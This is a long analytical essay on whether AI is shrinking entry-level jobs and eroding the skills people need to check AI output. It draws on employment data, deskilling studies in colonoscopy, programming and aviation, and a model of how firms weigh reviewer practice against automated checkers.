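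Their result is compatible with the payroll figures, because a graduate who hoped to become an analyst but took a job as a hotel receptionist counts as employed. According to Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in their sample fell by only about 2 per cent. For the supply of supervisors, the occupation matters more than the unemployment rate, since the receptionist isn't learning to read a company's accounts.

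In June 2026 unemployment was 5.7 per cent among Americans aged 22 to 27 with a degree and 4.1 per cent among all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But Raderman points out that recent graduates have usually had the higher rate since late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, according to EPI's *Class of 2026*. They are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so a weak economy fits the rise better than AI does.

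### Germany and other countries

In Germany, too, the weak economy is the most likely explanation for the fall in young people's employment. The Institute for Employment Research (IAB) studied an average of 22.3 million full-time employees between 2022 and 2025. Employment growth was higher in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, by almost 6 points among people in their thirties and about 5 points among those aged 40 to 64, according to Dow Jones' *IAB*. Among people in their twenties, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 1.2 points, a larger fall than in less exposed ones. The link with AI was not statistically significant, though it grew stronger over time. The clearest warning signs were in manufacturing and in occupations that don't usually require a degree, where few people had been looking for them.

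Hansen (2026), in *IAB-Studie*, notes that the researchers measured where firms could use AI rather than where they do. A firm may have stopped hiring in an exposed occupation without buying any AI software.

A new indicator from the ifo Institute in Munich looks more alarming. According to Hahn's *KI und Arbeitsmarkt*, full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in Germany's most exposed occupations has fallen by 14 per cent since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations has grown by 1.8 per cent. The IAB looked at a different age group and accounted for the recession and remote work, whereas ifo's figure is a plain headcount. Krone's *Berufseinsteiger spüren KI-Folgen als Erste* reports that ifo's researchers say demographic change, longer education or the difficulty of training people at home may have contributed.

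International studies suggest that AI plays a smaller role, at least for juniors. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises several of them. An International Monetary Fund paper covering 110 economies found that job adverts for occupations exposed to AI declined relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived. A Swedish study, however, found a decline among young workers in exposed occupations.

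Few studies measure whether employers use AI, and those that do also disagree. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. In the United States, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger identified firms advertising for people to introduce AI and found that junior employment fell at those firms, mainly because they hired more slowly. Neither result is decisive, because two years is a short time for firms to reorganise their work, and firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

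### What managers say they would hand to AI

Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers to find out which junior work is at risk. Between June and August 2026, managers from 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and professional services, answered a one-page questionnaire. It asked them to imagine that their firm needed a lasting increase in capacity for work that entry-level staff typically do. About half, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks such as maintaining data or doing simple research. The others read about tasks that need judgement, such as interpreting information or preparing recommendations for individual clients.

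The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another junior, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average for standardised tasks was 3.21. For complex tasks it was 0.54 points lower, after adjusting for differences between the firms and managers. The managers also rated how important it was for a person to review the AI's results. The average was 4.32 for standardised tasks and 0.15 points higher for complex ones.

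Before reading the scenario, the managers had said how they expected AI to affect their firm's hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hires | 31% | 25% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hires | 6% | 10% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect to increase hiring of experienced people, who could check what the AI produces. On average, managers expected to hire fewer experienced people and fewer juniors, with a larger drop for juniors. Nearly all of them want a person to review the output, but few plan to recruit anyone to do it. They may be relying on their current staff, but those people will eventually retire.

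The answers concern an imagined situation, and nobody recorded how many people the firms went on to hire. Business conditions also influenced the answers. Among firms with falling revenue that expected further falls, 42 per cent thought AI would reduce their junior hiring, compared with 29 per cent of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Some managers at the declining firms may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

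The experiment still helps narrow down premise 4. The work managers would most readily hand over is probably the work that teaches juniors least, though under the apprenticeship bargain that work helps pay for their training.

### What junior posts now ask for

The content of the remaining junior posts seems to be changing. A study of software jobs by Westby, Modestino and Cheng, described by Rost and Stephany, found that junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, and that the remaining junior adverts asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication. Lambert and Schindler found that adverts have shifted towards applicants with more than three years of experience, though they attribute this mainly to remote work.

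Job adverts show what employers would like, which may differ from the work their staff do. An employer who can choose among hundreds of applicants may ask for three years' experience simply because it can get it. AI has also made adverts easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors report evidence that some employers now post jobs they have less intention of filling.

Consultancies report larger changes. Haufe's *Keine Einstiegsjobs mehr wegen KI?* cites a PwC report that junior jobs now require skills that usually come with experience, such as leadership, seven times as often. It also cites a survey by Oliver Wyman and the New York Stock Exchange, in which the share of companies cutting junior positions rose from 17 to 43 per cent within a year. The PwC figure means little without the starting point, since a rise from one advert in 1,000 to seven would also be sevenfold. The survey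 figure counts a company that drops a single post the same as one that closes its graduate programme. Both consultancies also sell advice on reorganising work, which is another reason to wait for independent figures.

### Finance, law and accounting

Official records suggest that employment of young people has fallen in these fields. Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau compared employment by age and industry since the end of 2022. According to Klement, in *Graduating in the age of AI*, jobs for 22- to 24-year-olds fell in the industries most exposed to AI, while older workers in those industries saw no similar fall. These industries include finance, insurance and professional services such as law and accounting. Tucker also found that some of these trends began in the pandemic.

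Lambert and Schindler compare financial analysts, who can easily work from home, with carpenters on building sites, who can't. Their rough estimates suggest that by 2025, relative to carpenters, about one in 20 new analyst hires was a senior person instead of a junior one. That is a noticeable change, but most young people who would have become analysts still could. In Germany, ifo lists accounting and bookkeeping offices among the places most exposed to AI. In Rost and Stephany's survey, 43 per cent of large firms in the information economy expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring.

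None of these figures counts trainees separately. A trainee auditor and a receptionist of the same age at the same firm both appear as young employees in professional services, and asset managers are grouped with banks and insurers. An audit firm that replaced its young receptionists with software and hired as many trainees as before might report the same totals as one that replaced its trainees and kept its receptionists. Useful figures would come from firms and professional bodies, and would show how many trainees start each year, how many qualify, and how many hours they spend on work that a senior colleague corrects.

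### How far premise 4 holds

Fewer young Americans work in the occupations most exposed to AI than one would expect from the growth of other jobs, and AI is probably one reason. This does not establish that entry-level work is disappearing. Outside the United States the evidence is thinner, and in most studies a weak economy or remote work explains at least as much as AI does. The cause matters because firms normally start hiring again after a recession, but a recovery gives them no reason to hire people for work that software does well. As ifo president Clemens Fuest says in Krone, a single firm can sensibly rely on AI and experienced staff, but the economy as a whole then has to find another way to train young people.

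Even the full 19 per cent would not by itself leave a profession without supervisors. Suppose a profession used to take on 1,000 juniors a year, and 200 of them eventually became competent reviewers. If it took on 810 and the same share became competent, it would get 162. It could make up the difference by raising that share from 20 to 25 per cent, for example by persuading more juniors to stay.

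Juniors' loss of practice could do more damage than the loss of entry-level jobs. If a profession kept all of its 1,000 juniors but let software do so much of their thinking that only one in ten became competent reviewers, it would have 100 reviewers. Payroll records would show no change until those juniors came up for senior posts.

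## What working with AI does to skill

Software that does the thinking in a job may keep juniors from developing skills and may cause experienced staff to lose theirs. Evidence for either effect has to come from tests of what people can do.

### Three kinds of harm

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Failure to acquire skill means never developing it, because a system did the work from which people learn it. A person can also learn something false from a system and mistake it for knowledge. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, calls the second harm "never-skilling" and the third "mis-skilling".

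All three could happen at the advisory firm that valued the lift maker, and each needs a different test.

| Harm | At the firm | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | A manager used to spot one-off payments in a company's accounts and no longer does | His results without the software before and after a period of using it, compared with those of similar managers who never used it |
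| Failure to acquire skill | A new analyst never learns to look for such payments | Beginners randomly assigned to learn with or without the software, and then all tested without it |
| Learning a wrong pattern | The software treats every good year as normal, and the analyst comes to believe that this is correct | The same test, using cases the software gets wrong, to see whether the analyst repeats its mistakes |

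Tests with the software switched on show none of these harms. Suppose the software catches 80 per cent of the errors in draft valuations, and an analyst working alone catches 60 per cent. If they miss errors independently of each other, together they catch 92 per cent. A year later the analyst alone catches only 30 per cent, but together they still catch 86 per cent. If the software has meanwhile improved to catch 90 per cent, the joint figure rises to 93 per cent, even though the analyst alone catches half the share of errors she once did.

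Hospitals face the same problem with software that helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, or camera examinations of the bowel. At American veterans' hospitals that received the software, the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent, while at the other hospitals it fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent. However, an editorial published with the study warned that the software might hide trainees' lack of skill until they have to work without it.

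### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish centres. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen. It ran only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

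The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was installed with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

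However, the study had no comparison group of centres that never installed the software, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come, so the mix of cases may have changed in ways they couldn't adjust for.

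Margondai and colleagues report that critics also point to other measures that did not fall significantly. This objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportion as the main result, although the study was too small to rule out chance. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

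In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors lost more skill than the software made up for, or something else, such as the workload, lowered detection both with and without the software.

Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Either would be bad for a patient examined without AI, but doctors who have only stopped searching carefully can start again immediately, without the practice needed to regain a lost skill.

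Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
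|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, after adjusting for differences between patients. But the study can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a fall to roughly 23 per cent and a rise to roughly 31 per cent. The less experienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which might have hidden some harm.

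The Norwegian study tested doctors after they had stopped using AI altogether, while those in Poland were still using it on other days, so the study is not an exact replication. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up the software, but less so for one whose software fails while its doctors are still using it regularly.

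Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a situation closer to the Polish one in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. At a Japanese hospital that had the software in half its examination rooms, adenoma detection in the other rooms did not decline between 2021 and 2023. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same. But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

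The Polish result is a good reason to test for deskilling, but it doesn't establish that AI caused any. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described the study as designed to generate hypotheses.

### Learning a programming library with an assistant

Failure to acquire skill is easier to study, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Their 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. All of them had to write short programs with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could produce the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

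Participants who had the assistant averaged 50 per cent, and those who had worked without it averaged 67 per cent. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and fixing faults in code. Participants without the assistant ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own, and they probably learned from doing so.

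How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Average scores were below 40 per cent among those who had it write all the code, those who came to rely on it more and more, and those who kept asking it to fix their errors. Scores averaged 65 per cent or more in three other groups:

- people who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves
- people who asked for explanations along with the code
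- people who had the assistant write code and then questioned it until they understood the result.

Those who asked only about concepts were also among the fastest, so learning didn't necessarily take longer. But these groups had only two to seven members each, and people chose how to use the assistant. More curious people may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

The quiz came straight after a short task, so it doesn't measure what anyone would remember a month later. Gan and Gan point out that the experiment is evidence about learning and doesn't measure how people's ability to check work declines over the years. Still, it supports premise 4 more directly than the employment figures do, because these beginners did the task and learned less from it.

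There is less evidence that people learn wrong patterns from AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Teng and co-authors in which medical students saw misleading explanations written by AI. They diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. The explanations misled them at the time, but to show that they had learned something false, the researchers would have to test them later on new cases without the AI.

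### What pilots forget

Aviation has a much longer record. In 2014 Stephen Casner and co-authors tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments reasonably well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

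Manual skill also needs practice. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach. They also cite a 1998 review by Arthur and co-authors, which found that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones when they don't use them.

If the pattern seen in pilots carries over to analysts, analysts have more to lose, because their work is almost entirely mental. Recognising a failed instrument is similar to noticing that a figure in a company's accounts can't be right. But a pilot has to keep track of the aircraft's position while it moves, whereas an analyst can stop to look up a rule or ask a colleague. Forgetting some of the things that pilots forget would therefore delay an analyst by only a few minutes.

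Casner and his co-authors also found that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the mental tasks. This may mean that following what the automation does helps pilots keep their skill, or only that better pilots are more attentive. If following along does help, a reviewer may keep her skill by reading the files and lose it by approving them unread.

### Few studies of office work

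Few studies test whether accountants, auditors, analysts or lawyers get worse at working without AI after using it for some time. None from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure this as directly as the colonoscopy studies do. Direct evidence of deskilling is scarce even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found it in only one study, the Polish one.

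*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Tapani Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an older case from accounting, in which a firm's staff had relied for years on software to keep accounts of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, it discovered that its accountants no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss. The case shows that professional accountants can lose the skill to do work they are still responsible for, though a single firm can't show how common this is.

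The more recent evidence from offices is largely self-reported. In a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, cited by Margondai and colleagues, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. This could lead to deskilling, but it could also be a sensible way to save effort on tasks that AI does well.

### When people learn from AI

AI can also teach. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Less experienced agents gained much more, and the most experienced gained little.

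These figures come from work done with the assistant, so they don't show by themselves whether the agents became more skilled. But when the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had evidently learned something. The system had learned the habits of the company's best agents, so it may have passed on some of the tacit knowledge that juniors otherwise get by sitting next to a good colleague.

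Professional players of the board game Go also made better decisions after programs had surpassed the best humans, according to Minkyu Shin and co-authors (2023), who examined millions of moves from seven decades of games. The players study with programs but compete without them, so the gain is in their unaided skill. Go is unusually well suited to learning from a program because the program can show at once which move would have been better, while an analyst can't get such immediate feedback on whether the lift maker will grow by 3 or 4 per cent.

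Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors, using existing records. There is much more evidence on calculators. Reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving. But a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, and a language model can make that decision too. This is a plausible reason to expect more harm from language models, but the evidence so far is limited.

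People can also lose a skill without harm. Few accountants today could add a long column of figures as quickly as their predecessors, and their clients are no worse off. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with a reliable aid may put less effort into spotting growths and more into making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

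### Does a worse worker make a worse supervisor?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that using AI weakens the abilities people need to supervise it. This claim goes further than the evidence on deskilling, because someone who does a task worse without AI may still be able to catch the AI's mistakes.

In the experiment with default judgments, for example, people caught most of the AI's mistakes even though they did worse than the AI when working alone. Good supervision depends on whether the supervisor still has the specific skills needed to detect errors. At the advisory firm, the manager might lose any of the following.

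| Skill | Does he need it to catch an error in the software's valuation? |
|---|---|
| Building the spreadsheet from nothing | Rarely, as long as he can follow one that someone else has built |
| Remembering the valuation formula | No, because he can look it up |
| Knowing how fast a lift maker's cash usually grows | Yes, or a jump from €1.9 million to €2.4 million will look normal |
| Reading the notes to the accounts for one-off payments | Yes, unless the software reliably flags them |

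If he loses only the first two skills, he might need two days for a valuation that used to take one, but still be as good a supervisor as before. Without the third, he may not notice that there is something to look up.

Gan and Gan describe an earlier study by one of them that sorted more than 19,000 descriptions of work tasks by whether the task was to produce an output or to judge whether one was correct. An organisation could use the same distinction to record which kind of work its people still do. The two kinds often draw on the same skill, though. A doctor who checks a colonoscopy AI for missed growths has to find them unaided, so losing that ability immediately makes her a worse supervisor. But to reject a false alarm, she only has to recognise healthy tissue at the spot the software has marked, and she practises this every day she uses the software.

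The best evidence gives some reason for concern, because the harm appeared in skills that supervisors need. Shen and Tamkin's participants fell furthest behind on finding faults, and Casner's pilots had trouble recognising failed instruments. The consequences for supervision would be much smaller if the programmers had only forgotten Trio's commands and the pilots had only become clumsier at the controls. But neither study measured how well people supervised an AI system.

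The question is harder for juniors, because the manager learned what a suspicious year looks like while building valuations by hand. He can forget how to build them now, but a junior may still need to learn. Or she might learn just as much by reviewing the software's valuations with someone who corrects her. A firm could test this by having half its new analysts build 20 valuations and the other half review 20, with the same manager correcting both groups. It could then give everyone another 20 valuations with planted errors and compare how many errors each group catches.

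## How an organisation can keep people able to check

A firm that finds its reviewers losing skill may decide that stopping the decline isn't worth the money. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model of verification capacity, a firm that knows exactly what it is giving up can still make this choice, because its automated check is so good that keeping people in practice no longer pays. Whether its clients suffer depends on how often the check fails, how fast people can relearn the work, and what else can protect them in the meantime.

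### How a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Suppose the advice firm buys a checker, a second program that looks for errors in the first one's recommendations. In the model, evidence about a recommendation comes from three sources, and their contributions add up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

Here d′ measures how well people and software together tell wrong outputs from right ones. The baseline is what a person untrained in the task would notice. Gan and Gan set it at 0.25 and hold the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, so an untrained person without a checker catches about 13 per cent of errors.

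Human skill adds less when the checker is better. With no checker, raising human skill from 2 units to 3 increases the detection rate from 44 to 56 per cent. With a weak checker of 2.25 units, the same improvement increases the rate from 68 to 76 per cent. With a strong checker of 16 units, the rate goes from 99.6 to 99.7 per cent, because hardly any errors are left to catch.

Practice still costs as much as before, however, because staff who do routine work by hand produce less. Without practice or training, they lose 15 per cent of their skill each period. The firm weighs the cost of practice against the errors that skill prevents, including those it would prevent if the checker failed. But a working checker has only a 3 per cent chance of failing in the next period. If the checker is good enough, the firm does best to drop practice and keep a little cheap training.

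Gan and Gan calculated what three firms would do after a long spell without failures.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | When it first fails | After five periods | After ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The firm with the best checker misses fewer than one error in 100 while the checker works, but almost four in five when the checker first fails. Its staff start rebuilding their skill at once, and after ten periods the firm is only 6 points behind the one with the weakest checker. But failures in this illustration last about eight periods on average, so many end before the staff have caught up.

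These figures come from a calculation, and nobody has observed them in a real firm. Gan and Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism. They assume that people and the checker supply independent evidence, that people make full use of the checker's results, and that the firm knows at once when it has failed. They also assume that managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error.

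Gan and Gan also assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. But a change in the firm's products might both disrupt the checker and cause new errors, which would make a weak reserve more dangerous. Some tools also make expertise more valuable, for example by showing an experienced adviser evidence that only she can interpret, and a firm with such a tool might have good reason to keep more skill.

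### Why retraining can come too late

In the illustration, new training takes effect in the next period. If it takes longer, the firm needs a larger reserve from the start. Suppose it requires a skill level of 1, loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training counts. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before help arrives. To have 1 left in the fourth period, it must start with:

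1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

The advice firm can do the same calculation. If it wants its reviewers to catch 60 per cent of errors without the checker, at their usual false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, they need a d′ of 1.90, or 3.60 when squared. Subtracting Gan and Gan's baseline of 0.25 leaves 3.35 units of skill. If a period is a quarter of a year and the other figures stay the same, the reviewers must start with 3.35 × 1.372, or 4.60 units, enough to catch 71 per cent of errors.

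| Quarter without the checker | Reviewers who start at 60% | Reviewers who start at 71% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 71% |
| Second | 56% | 67% |
| Third | 53% | 64% |
| Fourth | 50% | 60% |

The decline during the failure does this firm little harm. With 25 wrong recommendations a quarter, reviewers who start by catching 60 per cent of them miss about 45 over the year, instead of the 40 they would miss without the decline. This calculation probably overstates the harm, because reviewers get practice from reading files without the checker.

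Skill lost before the failure matters much more. If the reviewers had gone three years without practice and lost 10 per cent of their skill each quarter, they would catch only 29 per cent of errors when the checker failed, and would miss about 18 in the first quarter.

The firm can also make up for some lost skill by accepting more false alarms. In the fourth quarter, the reviewers whose detection rate has dropped to 50 per cent could get it back to 60 by flagging about 8 per cent of correct recommendations instead of 5. The extra false alarms, about 80 of them, would cost about €4,000 at €50 each. Gan and Gan's firm with the best checker could raise its detection rate at the first failure from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent by accepting a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. This works for a few months if colleagues know why they are getting so many queries.

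### What reactor operators and pilots have to practise

In some industries, regulators set a minimum amount of practice. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator at a nuclear power station must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job.

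A quiet shift gives an operator little practice with emergencies, so the rules also require exercises, which may take place on a simulator. Operators practise responding to a loss of reactor coolant every year and to the failure of an automatic control system every two years. They must also pass an operating test every year.

The rule for American airline pilots, *Pilot qualification* in the same code, requires three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Pilots may use an approved simulator in both cases. *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* in the magazine Flying says this is routine for relief pilots on international flights.

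Three landings are easy to count, but they don't test the mental skills that pilots in Casner's study had most trouble with. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

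The auditors visited nine airlines. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. A pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a test, to reduce the risk of a mistake.

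Asking pilots how often they flew by hand would not have shown whether they had kept their skills. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 per cent of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. As a group, they still scored below the FAA's standard when they had to fly with only basic instruments.

European rules are no stricter on this point. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommends practice in manual flying but doesn't require it. Airlines' policies range from using full automation at all times except take-off and landing to switching automation off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA advises airlines to use flight data to monitor how manual flying affects precision, so that they can weigh the benefits of flying manually against the drawbacks.

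Gan and Gan suggest that an office could copy the three main parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without the software, and a supervised return for anyone who falls behind. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch rather than on hours worked. This is sensible because a reviewer can spend an hour on unaided checking and learn nothing if nobody tells her what she missed.

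### Testing reviewers without the software

To measure how well reviewers find errors on their own, the firm switches off the checker, gives them files they haven't seen before and records both missed errors and false alarms. Real errors are too rare to test people on, so someone has to plant most of the errors in these files.

At half an hour a file, a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound files would take 100 hours and measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish reviewers who catch 60 per cent of errors from those who catch 30 per cent, but not from those who catch 50 per cent. To detect a slow decline, a firm has to pool several tests, and it needs a baseline from before the checker was in use.

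Testing the checker and the reviewers separately can also reveal automation bias. Suppose the reviewers alone catch 60 per cent of errors and the checker alone catches 80 per cent, both at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. By the model's formula, together they should catch about 93 per cent. If they catch only 85 per cent, the reviewers may be deferring to the checker, or both may be relying on the same information.

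Repeating the checker's test on current files can reveal that the checker is failing even though it appears to be running normally. For example, if clients start asking about a new kind of pension that the checker handles badly, its score will fall.

### Replacing the lost practice

According to premise 5, nothing else replaces the practice that juniors lose, at least not in time. Several things might replace it, and they would also help experienced reviewers stay in practice.

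Simulation is cheaper in an office than in an aircraft, because a practice file can look exactly like a real one. A reviewer reads the file, gives a verdict and then learns what she missed. According to a 2011 review that Gan and Gan cite, simulation with deliberate practice taught medical trainees specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. But practice can be too predictable. The American auditors cite a 2013 NASA study in which pilots' responses to emergencies they had rehearsed did not carry over well to less predictable conditions. Most of the firm's practice files should therefore be sound, and the flaws in the rest should vary.

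Reviewers can also judge a sample of real files unaided, recording a verdict before the checker looks at the same file. The second look protects the client and gives the reviewer feedback. The best evidence for this practice is the study of airline pilots in which recent practice predicted how well they flew manually better than total experience did. That study compared pilots at a single point in time, so greater skill may have led pilots to fly by hand more often, rather than the other way round.

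The choice of files affects whether people stay willing to check them. Faas and colleagues held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of 82 test answers. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or to make sure that borderline cases were fair. They had only 20 minutes, about 15 seconds an answer, so the time limit may have caused some of the frustration. Still, a firm could fill part of the sample with borderline files, as long as it also includes some random ones to catch errors in files that look easy.

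A junior who reviews the software's output beside a senior colleague gets real cases and corrections without producing every file herself. The senior should ask her to explain the result, because she may not understand it even if it looks perfect. Tsim and colleagues mention a trainee doctor who struggled to explain the reasoning behind a flawless AI-written note. The earlier research on young software engineers suggests that sitting near colleagues helps, but it doesn't show that reviewing teaches as much as doing the work.

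The firm can also decide which tasks a junior may hand to AI. Tsim and colleagues propose four categories, which at the firm that valued the lift maker could work as follows:

- The AI does a task that the junior can't yet do or check, such as translating a foreign contract.
- The AI helps while the junior makes the judgement. For example, she estimates the growth rate herself and then asks for objections.
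- The junior and the AI combine their strengths on work she already knows well, such as testing a valuation under hundreds of assumptions.
- The junior learns from a person and leaves the AI out, as when she and her manager discuss which figures look suspicious.

A task should change category as the junior improves. Nobody has yet tested the predictions of Tsim and colleagues' theoretical framework, but it fits the finding that programmers who asked an assistant only about concepts learned more than those who had it write their code. However, the framework relies on learners to judge what they know. In a 2019 study that Tsim and colleagues cite, at least 95 per cent of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their own performance with virtual patients. A manager should therefore choose the category, at least at first.

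The table gives rough yearly costs for the advice firm if an hour costs €60 for a reviewer and €30 for a junior.

| Substitute | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Practice files | Three reviewers read 50 each, and a reviewer spends 100 hours writing them: €10,500 | The firm, unless others share the files |
| Unaided work on 5% of real files | 500 files at half an hour each: €15,000, less the time that checking with software would have taken | The firm, or its clients through higher fees |
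| A junior beside a senior | Two hours a week for both of them: €9,000 per junior | The firm, or the junior through lower pay |
| Limits on what juniors hand to AI | An hour a day of slower work: €7,500 per junior | The firm, or the junior through lower pay |

With one junior, all four would cost about €42,000 a year, or 12 per cent of the €360,000 spent on the reviewers' time. That is affordable, so premise 5 looks too strong if it means that no substitute exists. It is more plausible as a prediction that firms won't pay for one.

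### Why each firm leaves the training to others

Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at MIT, warns that companies will lose their "apprenticeship ladder" if they automate routine work too quickly (Fore, 2026, *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire*). But much of that loss falls on other companies, which is the same problem Becker described.

Suppose ten banks each train one mortgage reviewer a year, at a cost of €100,000 after subtracting the value of the trainee's work. One bank stops training and instead hires a trained reviewer from a competitor for a bonus of €30,000. It saves €70,000, and the competitor is left with a vacancy. If all ten banks do the same, they save €1 million in training costs in the first year, but can then hire only from each other's shrinking staff.

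Reviewers' salaries would eventually rise. But the extra money would go to the reviewers, so it would give juniors a reason to want training without giving any bank a reason to provide it. If training takes several years, the higher salaries would also come too late to prevent the shortage.

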